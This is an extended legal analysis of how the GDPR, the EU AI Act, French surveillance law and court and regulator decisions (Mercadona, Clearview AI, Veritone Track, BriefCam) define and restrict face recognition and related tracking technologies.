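The obvious weakness of a purpose test is that the company states its own purpose. Regulators can check that statement against the system's design, including whether the software stores templates and what it compares them with. This is still easier than deciding what a string of numbers could reveal to someone else, which the reasoning in *Zellmer* got wrong.

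Article 4(14) mentions confirming an identity, but Article 9(1) mentions only identifying, which has made it unclear whether Article 9 covers verification (one-to-one checks). In 2020 the Spanish data protection agency said that it generally did not. The agency reversed itself in November 2023, following guidance from the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators agree on how to read the GDPR. Spanish employers who had relied on the earlier view to use fingerprint clocks then needed an exception under Article 9, which most of them did not have.

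### Two advertising screens and a hotel

The Board's Guidelines 3/2019, on video cameras, distinguish between categorising people and recognising them. In one example, a shop owner uses cameras to choose advertisements by the customer's age and sex. According to the Board, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, such a system falls outside the biometric rules if it "does not generate biometric templates in order to uniquely identify persons" and merely classifies them.

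In the other example, the shop stores templates so that its screens can recognise customers when they return or move to another part of the shop, and continue the tailored advertising. The shop never learns the customers' names, but the Board still calls this biometric identification because the system is meant to detect and track specific individuals.

The European Data Protection Board treats singling someone out as identifying them, even without a name. The Future of Privacy Forum had put this kind of tracking in the middle tier of its framework, which calls for notice and a chance to opt out. The Board's reading moves it to the top tier, where a shop needs explicit consent. Apple's argument that grouping unnamed faces is not identification would probably fail before a European regulator, although the GDPR exempts what people do with their own photographs at home.

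The Board also considered the people a system is not looking for. In one example, a hotel wants its cameras to alert the manager when a VIP arrives, and the VIPs have all consented. To find them, the software also has to make a template of every other guest. Under the guidelines, the system is unlawful unless those guests have consented too, and in a similar example about a shop the Board adds that deleting the templates as quickly as possible does not change this. Clayton Zellmer, who was in much the same position as the other guests, lost his case. The Board's solution for an entrance is to have people start the scan themselves, for example by pressing a button, so that the camera captures only those who have agreed.

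### Mercadona

In July 2020 the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona began a trial of face recognition at the entrances of dozens of its shops to detect a few people whom criminal courts had banned from its premises, typically after thefts or attacks on staff. The software made a template of everyone who came in, including children and Mercadona's own employees, and compared it with those of the banned people. Mercadona said it deleted everyone else's data within 0.3 seconds.

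Mercadona argued that it was enforcing court orders and protecting the public. In February 2021, a court in Barcelona had already refused to let it use face recognition against two convicted men, because this served Mercadona's private interests more than any public one. Spain's data protection agency also decided against the company in July 2021. No Spanish law authorised a supermarket to do this, the shoppers had not consented, and the agency thought it disproportionate to scan everyone to find a few people. It set the fine at €3.15 million, of which €2 million was for processing without a legal basis or an Article 9 exception. Mercadona, which had ended the trial by then, paid early, which reduced the fine by 20 percent to €2.52 million.

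Almost none of the shoppers had an entry in Mercadona's gallery, so the system could not have named them. Under the reasoning in *Zellmer*, their templates would not have been identifiers. The purpose test avoids that result because it applies to the purpose of the whole operation. Mercadona scanned each shopper to find out whether they were on the list, and finding that someone is not on it requires the same comparison as finding that they are. I think most people who were scanned would find the purpose test closer to what happened to them, though it also means that a template kept for 0.3 seconds can need the same consent as one kept for years.

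### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of photographs from the web, made templates of the faces in them and sold searches to the police. An officer uploads a picture and receives similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The system can identify people and is used for that purpose, so it meets both of the GDPR's conditions for specially protected biometric data. European regulators have agreed that it is unlawful.

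| Regulator | Year | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million, which Clearview appealed |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

The distinction between a photograph and a biometric template can limit a remedy, as an early case shows. In January 2021 the Hamburg regulator took up a complaint from Matthias Marx, a local computer scientist who had found that he was in Clearview's database. It ordered the company to delete the mathematical representation of his face, but not the photographs of him.

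The French regulator, by contrast, ruled against Clearview without needing the biometric rules. It held that Clearview had no legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data, and had obstructed people who asked for access or deletion. The Dutch regulator also relied on Article 9, comparing face templates to fingerprints. Ordinary data protection law may be enough against a company that collects everyone's face without telling them, and whether the data counts as biometric matters more in closer cases such as the advertising screens.

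Regulators have found it harder to collect fines from Clearview than to establish violations. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The Dutch regulator said it would look into whether the company's directors could be personally liable.

The British case was about whether the law applied to Clearview at all. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and that law covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview served only foreign police and security bodies, whose activities it held were outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that a private company does not escape the law because its customers are foreign states,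 and that monitoring can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later use, even if nobody is watching. The ruling therefore gives some weight to what a database makes possible, even before anyone searches it for a particular person. The Upper Tribunal did not restore the fine itself, and sent Clearview's appeal back to the lower tribunal to decide the remaining issues.

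### When a category is itself sensitive

Software that only categorises people usually falls outside the biometric part of Article 9, but it can come under another part. The prohibition also covers data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data concerning health or sexual orientation, but it does not list age or sex.

The EU Court of Justice read these words broadly in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can usually tell from it whether the partner is a man or a woman, and so infer the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data from which someone can deduce sensitive information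 counts as processing sensitive data.

On this reasoning, using software to estimate a shopper's ethnicity from a camera image would fall within Article 9 if the estimate relates to an identifiable person, even though the software makes no template. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. Even an estimate of sex could become sensitive, for instance if a system recorded that two identifiable men had come in holding hands.

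Taken literally, this would undo much of Recital 51, since most photographs of faces reveal something about ethnic origin and some show a headscarf or a hearing aid. The Board's video guidelines, which predate both rulings, avoid this problem by basing the test on purpose. Article 9 applies once somebody processes footage to deduce sensitive facts, so footage of a person in a wheelchair is not health data merely because the wheelchair is visible. This approach is hard to reconcile with the Court's remark that the company's aim is irrelevant, and how the two apply to ordinary photographs remains unsettled.

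The GDPR's treatment of age and ethnicity estimation fits awkwardly into a scheme of capability tiers. The two are the same kind of task, and a developer could train the same network to do either, but the GDPR puts them in different legal classes because of what the result reveals about a person.

### The Digital Omnibus and "sole control"

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws to make compliance cheaper. It would leave the definition of biometric data unchanged but add an exception to Article 9 for verification. A company could verify a person's identity biometrically without relying on explicit consent if that person had sole control of the biometric data or the means of verification. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* connects the change with the EU's planned digital identity wallet, which also relies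 on credentials that users control.

The main issue has become the meaning of "sole control". The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft the member states discussed in May, says the person must be able to decide when and how the data are used, "without the controller having the technical capacity to access" them in decrypted form. ("Controller" is the GDPR's word for whoever decides why and how to process data.) The template could be stored on the person's device, or on the company's server if it is encrypted and only the person holds the key.

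The Council's draft sets a capability test, but applies it to the company instead of the template. A company's inability to read encrypted data would count strongly in its favour. Judge Rosenstengel gave encryption less weight in the Apple case, where she held that Apple could control faceprints it was unable to read.

The draft limits the exception to one-to-one comparison and separately defines identification as comparison against a database to find out who someone is. Under the draft, companies should also prefer non-biometric methods where possible. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had asked for something similar in a joint opinion of February 2026. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that they welcomed the exception, but according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted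 the recital to say that companies should use less intrusive checks where reasonable.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. Talks between the two can begin only after that. The votes against were not necessarily about biometrics, since the package also covers cookies and AI training, and Germany had wanted its effects assessed first.

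EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, objects to the biometric exception, listing it among several new ways sensitive data could reach companies. It stresses that the exception would apply when companies "say" the information stays under the person's control. The Council's definition partly addresses this concern by requiring that the company be technically unable to read the data, but someone would still have to inspect the system to confirm that.

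Airlines and airports think the exception is too narrow. On October 1, 2026, the airline association IATA, the airport association ACI Europe and three technology companies formed a coalition to ask for "technology-neutral" rules, according to ATC News' *New Travel Industry Coalition Calls for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). The coalition wants passengers to be able to choose between biometric and manual checks. In *Digital Omnibus*, a presentation for IATA, Cairney and Jouannin explain that the industry prefers a "one-to-some" model, in which a passenger shares a face image once and cameras at security and boarding then recognise it. They argue that under a strict one-to-one model, the passenger would have to give permission again at each step and would queue much as now.

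Their presentation overstates the restriction by saying that biometric data could be stored only on the passenger's device. The Council's May draft also allows encrypted storage elsewhere if the passenger alone holds the key. The Omnibus would also add an exception while keeping the existing one for explicit consent, so airports would not obviously lose a legal basis they have today. But consent has not been enough for the model they want. In May 2024 the Board examined four ways of using face recognition on passengers who had agreed to it. It accepted in principle the two in which passengers held the template or the key to it, and rejected the two in which an airport or airline kept a central database that it could read and search.

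When the gallery holds only the passengers on one flight, the risk of error gives little reason to regulate a search more strictly than a one-to-one check. The better reason is that an airport able to read its passengers' templates could have them stolen or use them for something else. A rule aimed at that danger needs to be based on who holds the key to the templates, because the number of faces in the gallery is a poor guide to the risk of theft or misuse.

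## The EU AI Act: separate rules for each use of a face

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies alongside the GDPR, which covers what organisations do with personal data. The AI Act covers the software, including who may sell it and who may use it. The Act is the fullest example so far of a statute that divides face software by function, with separate definitions and duties for verifying, categorising and identifying people and for reading their emotions. The duties also depend on where the software runs, who operates it and why, and these facts often matter more than the function.

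### Definitions by function

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR's definition is the same but also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the legislators left the condition out because they also wanted to regulate software that identifies nobody. A program that infers anger from a frown may use measurements too crude to identify a person. Under the GDPR's definition, its maker could argue that it used no biometric data. Estée Lauder escaped the Illinois statute in a similar way, because nobody showed that its lipstick tool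 could identify shoppers. The GDPR keeps its own definition, so the same measurements can be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

The Act then defines what software may do with such data:

- Verification and identification keep their technical meanings, a one-to-one check and a database search.
- Categorisation assigns people to groups, unless this is "ancillary" to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.
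- Emotion recognition identifies or infers emotions or intentions.
- Remote identification is identification without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance. It is "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay, and "post" (later) if they don't.

The European Commission's *Recital 17* says that remote identification should be "defined functionally", whatever the technology. In the Act, a system's function is what it is intended to do, rather than everything it could do. A categorisation system, for instance, is one "for the purpose of" assigning people to categories. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, generally sets this purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A customer who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties.

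| Function | Rule | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | No high-risk duties | |
| Categorisation by age or sex | Notice to the people exposed | Lawful crime detection |
| Categorisation by ethnic origin or health | Notice and high-risk duties | No notice for lawful crime detection |
| Categorisation by race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Ban | Labelling of lawfully acquired datasets; some police work |
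| Emotion recognition | Notice and high-risk duties; ban at work and in education | Medical and safety reasons, for the ban |
| Later remote identification | High-risk duties; authorisation for some police searches | First identification of a suspect, for the authorisation |
| Live remote identification | High-risk duties; ban on police use in public places | Certain victims, threats and serious crimes, for the ban |
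| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Ban | |

Article 50(3) requires the notices, Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and Article 5 contains the bans. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, who must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, build in logging and human oversight, and test its accuracy. For remote identification, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for the police.

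### Stepping up to the camera

An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport chip performs verification, so the high-risk duties don't apply. The legislators thought such checks were likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights compared with systems that can process many people's faces without their involvement.

One-to-many systems can also fall outside the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a power plant whose entrance camera checks each arrival against a database of everyone allowed in. This is technically identification, but it is not remote because employees present themselves to the camera. By the same reasoning, the AI Act groups the airline gate that searches a gallery of 300 passengers with the phone lock rather than the police search.

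People are actively involved only if they consciously step in front of a camera placed for that purpose; knowing about the cameras is not enough. A face-operated ticket gate in a metro station therefore does not count as remote identification, but a ceiling camera in the same station does. Active involvement does not require much choice. The European Commission's 2026 draft treats a suspect photographed in custody as actively involved in the search that follows.

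The test gives odd results when a gate also checks for wanted people. The 2025 guidelines describe a nuclear plant where the gate turns someone away and then searches for their face on a terrorist watchlist. The Commission says this is not remote identification because the person walked up to an obvious camera. The 2026 draft reaches the same result for a watchlist check at the entrance to a fenced event, but says a passport gate becomes a remote identification system if it simultaneously compares the traveller with a criminal database such as Interpol's. The traveller also walked up to an obvious camera, and the Commission gives no reason for the difference.

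Another example in the draft is a "smart corridor" that films people from several angles as they walk into a concert without stopping. The Commission considers these concertgoers active participants because they registered beforehand. But people who have not registered can walk in too, and the system has to scan their faces before staff can turn them away. The data protection board required consent from hotel guests in the same position, while the Commission's draft barely mentions unregistered people.

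### Sorting people into groups

The duties for categorisation depend on the category. A camera that guesses a customer's sex to choose an advertisement, or a customer's age before a tobacco sale, requires only a notice, because age and sex are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data. Software that infers disease from the way a patient walks is high-risk, and inferring religion from a face is illegal.

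The hardest line to draw is between race, which falls under the ban, and ethnic origin, which the 2026 draft puts in the high-risk class. The GDPR treats "racial or ethnic origin" as one item. According to the European Commission, a system that claims to deduce race from a voice is illegal, but one that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not. The draft's high-risk examples include airport cameras that infer passengers' ethnic origin. A vendor would therefore have good reason to describe its product as an ethnicity classifier to avoid the ban.

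The word "claims" matters in the first of those examples because the ban depends on what the system is for. Nobody has to prove that the software can really infer a person's race from their voice or their religion from their appearance. A ban that applied only above some level of measured accuracy would leave the least reliable products on the market.

Two exceptions protect ordinary uses. The first covers features that are both ancillary and strictly necessary for technical reasons. An online shop may offer a filter that analyses a customer's face to show how a product would look on it, because the filter has no use apart from selling the product. The Commission accepts photo filters on social networks for a similar reason. It does not extend the exception to a platform that infers users' politics from their pictures to send them political messages, because that feature may be ancillary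 to the advertising but is not strictly necessary for technical reasons.

The second exception covers labelling and filtering lawfully acquired datasets. A developer may label face images by ethnic group to check that no group is under-represented, since a model trained on unbalanced data may discriminate. The Act's own rules on data quality may even require such labels. Police may filter seized images of child abuse by age, eye colour or scars to help identify victims. Labelling training data can involve the same inference as a banned system, but the labels are for correcting a dataset or searching evidence. A company that reused them to decide how to treat the people in the pictures would lose the exception.

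### Smiles, anger and fatigue

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, where the people being watched have little power to refuse. Legislators also doubted that it works, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. So the ban rests partly on the technology's lack of ability, which would not normally trigger a capability threshold.

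The European Commission separates emotions from visible expressions and from physical states, and then applies the limits on place.

| Example | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often newsreaders smile | Not emotion recognition | A smile is a visible expression |
| Inferring from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Ban | The software infers an emotion at work |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state |
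| Judging the mood of written text | Not emotion recognition | The words are not biometric data |
| Reading anger in the voices of a call centre's staff | Ban | They are at work |
| Reading anger in the voices of its customers | High-risk | They are not at work there |
| A language app that reads a learner's emotions, used privately | High-risk | No educational institution is involved |
| The same app, if a school requires it | Ban | The school controls its use |

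The two call-centre examples could involve the same software, used on opposite ends of one telephone call. The Commission would allow its use even on staff for personal training, as long as the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's promotion.

The line around fatigue is the least secure of these. A camera in a lorry may measure how often the driver blinks and where they look, but much the same signals could suggest boredom, which an employer generally may not measure. The Commission deals with this partly through the exception for safety. An employer may monitor stress or lost concentration if either creates a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines, but may not use the results to assess the employee's performance. The Commission reads the exception narrowly, so preventing theft does not count as a safety reason, and a system for detecting burnout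 among staff remains illegal even though its purpose sounds medical.

### Live and later identification

The Act's best-known ban applies only when identification is live, remote, in a publicly accessible place and for law enforcement. It prohibits only the use of such a system, so a company may still develop and sell one.

The Act does not set a specific length of time that separates a live search from a later one. The European Commission proposes that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. Police who screen everyone entering a concert are running a live search, but if they film the entrance and run the software after the concert to find someone who caused trouble, the search counts as a later one. Police who secretly photograph someone with a phone and immediately search a database may fall under the ban on live searches,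 depending on the circumstances.

The Act draws this line because people have little chance to check or correct a live match before an officer acts on it. Live systems also let police follow somebody from camera to camera. The Commission acknowledges that the same devices increasingly do both live and retrospective matching, so a rule based on what a device can do could not separate the two uses.

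The ban applies only in publicly accessible places, which include a ticketed concert hall but not a prison, a chat room or the passport desks of an airport. It covers a shopping centre that looks for shoplifters on behalf of the police, but not one that does so on its own account. The Commission also lists a hotel's recognition of VIP guests as a use the ban does not cover, though the GDPR still applies.

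Police may use live identification for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Searching for a kidnapped child within a set area and period could qualify. In the Commission's counterexample, police in a van scan fans outside a football stadium for people on a watchlist that includes serious criminals, burglars and vulnerable people with mental health problems. Searches for some of these people might qualify individually, but the list is too broad and has no link to the match. Scanning a neighbourhood for a particular burglar would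 not qualify either, because burglary is not a listed crime.

Later searches are high-risk, and Article 26(10) requires authorisation for some of them. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission distinguishes "Who is the person?" from "Where is the suspect?" If police have footage of a stabbing and compare the attacker's face with their records, this is an initial identification and needs no authorisation. If they know the suspect and search camera footage to reconstruct his movements, they must request authorisation no later than 48 hours after starting, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. Searches for victims and missing people do not need this authorisation.

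This division puts the stricter control on tracking, which makes sense if surveillance is the main danger, but it does less about mistaken identity. The wrongful arrests in the United States described earlier followed searches in which officers tried to identify an unknown suspect by comparing a picture with a large gallery. The Act's main protections against that error are the high-risk duties and a rule that police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the software's output.

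The draft's own examples also blur the line between the two questions. When an airport first searches its cameras for a wanted man using pictures from social media, the search counts as an initial identification, even though the police want to know where he is. Further searches for him no longer count as initial once there has been a match. For either question, police may not run later identification without a link to a specific crime, threat or missing person, so scanning everyone who attended a demonstration just in case is unlawful.

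### Cameras and databases that could recognise people

Different parts of the Act treat unused capability differently. In one of the European Commission's 2025 examples, a city's police install cameras capable of live face recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and bars popular with gay people. The Commission says that installing the cameras is not prohibited, but using them to identify people indiscriminately is. People who pass such a camera cannot easily tell whether the police have switched the function on.

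The ban on scraping comes closer to a test of latent capability. It covers AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras. The Commission's example closely resembles Clearview AI. A database counts if it "can be used for facial recognition", even if that isn't its only purpose.

However, the Commission exempts databases used to train or test AI models, provided that nobody identifies the people in them. Many of these databases could serve as a gallery once somebody computed the templates, so the exemption makes the ban depend again on how a database is used. The ban also does not cover scraped voices, and it applies to databases built before February 2025 only if their owners expand them with AI-driven scraping. Data protection law still applies to all of these.

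Searching the web for one particular face is a harder case. The Commission calls this targeted scraping and doubts that the results form a database. Its 2026 draft treats as high-risk both finding "a terrorist living undercover" through a reverse image search and searching internet pictures that somebody has already indexed. But face software can only compare existing templates, so a service that can look for anyone needs templates of almost everyone. Police could therefore make a targeted search that works only because a company collected faces indiscriminately. The Commission's distinction is coherent for the person who searches, but it leaves open who may lawfully build the index.

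### Objections from campaigners and police

Digital rights groups, including EDRi, campaigned for a complete ban on remote identification in public places, whether live or after the fact. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions on live identification, and for a ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards. It gave up both bans in negotiations with the member states.

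Campaigners' strongest argument is that police who wait until a crowd has gone home can identify the same people from the same footage, and an archive lets them go back months. One of the Commission's own examples supports this. Police compare camera footage with photos on social media to identify someone who organised a street protest without notifying the city. The AI Act does not ban this search. The Commission answers that data protection law still applies and allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary, and it doubts that this search would qualify. It cites *Glukhin v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of face recognition against a peaceful protester disproportionate. The law does limit such searches, but the protester may have to go to court to show that this one was unlawful, and by then the police will have identified them.

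The objection about emotion recognition is harder to answer. If the ban is meant to protect people who can't easily refuse, someone facing a police officer or an asylum official deserves that protection at least as much as an office worker. The Act classifies lie detectors used by police and immigration authorities as high-risk, which requires documentation and testing. But testing is an awkward safeguard for a technology whose scientific basis the legislators doubted.

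Police have complained that the Act restricts them too much. In Germany, journalists used a public face search engine to find pictures of Daniela Klette, a fugitive from the Red Army Faction, before her arrest in 2024, and a police union asked why officers could not use such tools. London's police, who are outside the EU, regularly send out vans like the one in the football example and credit them with hundreds of arrests. On this view, the Act denies police a useful tool for common crimes while letting a supermarket use it against shoplifters. The reply is that police can detain people, and that a supermarket must still comply with the GDPR, which Mercadona failed to do.

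A more practical worry is that needing authorisation will delay investigators, especially those with huge collections of abuse images. The European Commission says in its draft that sorting files and searching for victims need no authorisation, and that countries can reuse their existing procedures for intercepting communications. One authorisation can also cover a specific group of suspects.

### Dates, enforcement and the 2026 amendments

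The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2, 2025, and authorities have been able to fine violators since August 2 of that year. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of them. The Commission's interpretations of the bans are therefore largely untested. They are also non-binding, and the EU Court of Justice has final authority over what the bans mean.

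The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on July 8, postponed them. This law is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties for the uses in Annex III, including all the biometric ones, now begin on December 2, 2027. The authorisation requirement for later police searches is in the same chapter, so it is postponed too. The notice requirements for categorisation and emotion recognition kept their original date of August 2, 2026.

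For now, the Act bans some uses of a face and requires notices for others, but most of the rules for the middle tier are not yet in force. A police force that runs later identification in December 2026 must follow data protection and criminal procedure law but does not yet need the AI Act's extra authorisation.

The same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans by selling a system intended to make such images. Unlike the biometric bans, they also cover a provider that sells a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images without adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council say that safeguards can include refusal training, filters and abuse detection, and that providers remain free to develop the underlying technical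 capabilities. Two companies could therefore start from the same image model, and only the one that released it without adequate safeguards would break the law.

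## Tracking people without their faces

When a law restricts one function, the people it restricts may still find a way to the same result, or keep the means of reaching it. With face recognition this has happened in three ways:

- Substitution: software follows people by their coats and hair instead of their faces.
- Transfer: an officer who may not run a face search gets the result from another police force.
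- Dormancy: a product still contains a face recognition function, but its operator leaves it switched off.

A wider legal definition might stop some of this, though it could also restrict software that nobody objects to.

### Veritone Track

Veritone, an American video analysis company, sells a tool called Track that finds people in recorded video. Users search by body size, gender, hairstyle, shoes, clothing or accessories, and the software can assemble a timeline of one person's movements across cameras and places. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reported that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors had used it in criminal investigations since August 2024. Police can add footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube and residents' doorbells. In May 2025 Veritone expected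 a version for live video within a year.

Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the idea behind Track came from asking how the company could still help to find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Track also works when a face is hidden or out of view. StateScoop (2024) reported that Veritone's website advertised Track as able to find suspects or missing people "without using biometric data". Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale* reports that the company also promoted it for monitoring large public gatherings.

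Veritone's claim about biometric data rests on the usual meaning of the term, which covers lasting features of the body such as a face, a fingerprint or a way of walking, but not a coat. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), replied that the term is far from clearly defined and that body size makes the boundary unclear. A Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although customers cannot search by it. The software therefore measures bodies as well as clothes, and Veritone's claim holds only if a feature must identify someone on its own to count as biometric.

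Wessler also argued that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter looks the same to the software every day. He thought that, for the person followed, being tracked across many videos was "pretty equivalent to face recognition". The comparison holds for following people but not for naming them, because Track has no gallery of names. Police who had traced a stranger through ten cameras would still need a witness or a payment record to learn who it was. Track belongs on the middle rung of the Future of Privacy Forum's ladder, with systems that recognise a returning person without knowing their identity. Two people in black coats may also be easier to confuse than two faces.

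Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, called Track a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video, and denied that it was for general surveillance. The ACLU's Jay Stanley said it was the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people broadly and at scale. Both descriptions can be true. If searching footage becomes quick enough, police can search it in cases that would never have justified weeks of viewing, and they can use recordings in which no face is visible.

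There is less evidence that police have used Track to get round a ban. The Marshall Project (2025) wrote that Track falls outside most of the relevant laws because it does not rely on biometric data, but this is a point about how the laws are worded, not how police have used Track. San Francisco and Oakland ban nearly all police face recognition, and Maine and Montana restrict it sharply. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether anyone was using Track in places with a ban.

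### How wide the definition would have to be

Adding body size to a list of biometric features would not achieve much, because Veritone could remove that feature and keep the rest. Even the AI Act's broad definition of biometric data, on which its rules for remote identification depend, covers physical and behavioural characteristics but not a red coat. A definition that reliably caught Track would have to describe the result, for example as software that picks out one person and follows them from recording to recording. (Compute thresholds for AI models have a similar weakness if a developer can reach the same ability with less training.)

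That definition would also cover station staff looking for a lost child in a yellow raincoat, or a broadcaster collecting every clip of one footballer by the number on his shirt. Most of Veritone's business is with media and entertainment companies, and only 6 percent with the public sector. A legislator could exclude the harmless cases by adding conditions about who is searching and for how long. For example, police might need a court's approval to follow one person through several days of footage, whatever the software measures. The rule would then be triggered mostly by how the software is used, and the capability would describe which software the rule covers.

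### France's list of permitted functions

In 2022 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took the view that police needed a specific law before they could use software to analyse public camera footage for suspicious behaviour. Parliament passed one in May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics. The law allowed software to analyse live video until March 31, 2025, but only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A prefect, who represents the state locally, had to approve each use, and each approval lasted at most a month. The software could not use biometric data or face recognition, or link its results with other personal data. It could only alert an operator to eight kinds of situation, which the government set by decree.

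The Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation, found that performance varied widely between them.

| Event | Technical performance |
|---|---|
| Entry into a restricted area, movement against the flow, overcrowding | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects, firearms | Uneven |
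| Fires, people on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory |

The software led to very few interventions. It was less useful during the Games than at ordinary concerts and matches because the venues already had so many police officers and guards. Operators had only about four months to calibrate it beforehand. The law made this harder, since the software could run only while an event needed protection and operators could not adjust it in advance.

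Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l’épreuve des JO*, notes that members of parliament agreed with the committee that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. A Sénat review found the results too patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. But the police and transport operators who had used it all praised it. They have a practical reason to want such help, because the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

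The French law did help stop something very like Track. SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP had joined a European research project, Prevent, on software that would spot an abandoned bag and then find its owner. The software would search for the owner by the colour of their clothes and their general shape, a method called "similarity search" that uses no biometric data. The two operators cancelled the tests they had planned for 2024. According to the Comité d’évaluation, one reason was that the state had taken over the choice of suppliers, and the other was that the 2023 law, which let software flag an abandoned bag, did not provide for finding individuals in this way.

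The list of permitted functions excluded similarity search, which the ban on biometric data would have allowed. Such a list excludes every new function until somebody adds it, including useful ones. For example, finding a bag's owner quickly might avoid the need to evacuate a station. The project's prototypes went ahead in Lisbon, Genoa and Barcelona.

The same limit applied to Veesion, a company whose software analyses shoppers' gestures for signs of theft. The CNIL found that the software did not comply with the GDPR. In June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend that finding, partly because the 2023 law allowed this sort of analysis only for the security of events.

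The list doesn't limit how long the software may stay in use, and Parliament has repeatedly tried to extend the experiment. Its first attempt was an amendment to a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck this down in April 2025 because it had no direct or indirect link with the original bill, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The next attempt was part of a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the extension, but it failed, and the experiment was extended to 2027.

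A broader security law known as RIPOST followed in the summer of 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the law extends the experiment to 2030 and allows the software around public buildings and other places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even without a special event. Authorisations can now last three months, and prefects can renew them for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net expects nearly permanent surveillance and describes a strategy of "small steps". The experiment's history supports that description, since it began with the Olympics and has now been extended twice despite inconclusive results. A rule about what the software may detect does not prevent its use from spreading to more places and longer periods.

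### BriefCam's unused function

The French list applies to live video. Investigators may analyse recordings with a judge's authority under a separate provision of the code of criminal procedure, so a tool like Track might be lawful in a French criminal investigation. The police have used a program called BriefCam to analyse recordings. It includes face recognition, which they were not supposed to use.

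In December 2024 the CNIL gave the interior ministry and six communes formal notice to correct failings in their use of BriefCam. It found that the police did not normally use the face function, but it had learned of one investigation in which they did. It also found that the ministry had recognised only in 2023 that the program came under the rules for investigative software. The CNIL received some of the compliance documents years late and had not received others.

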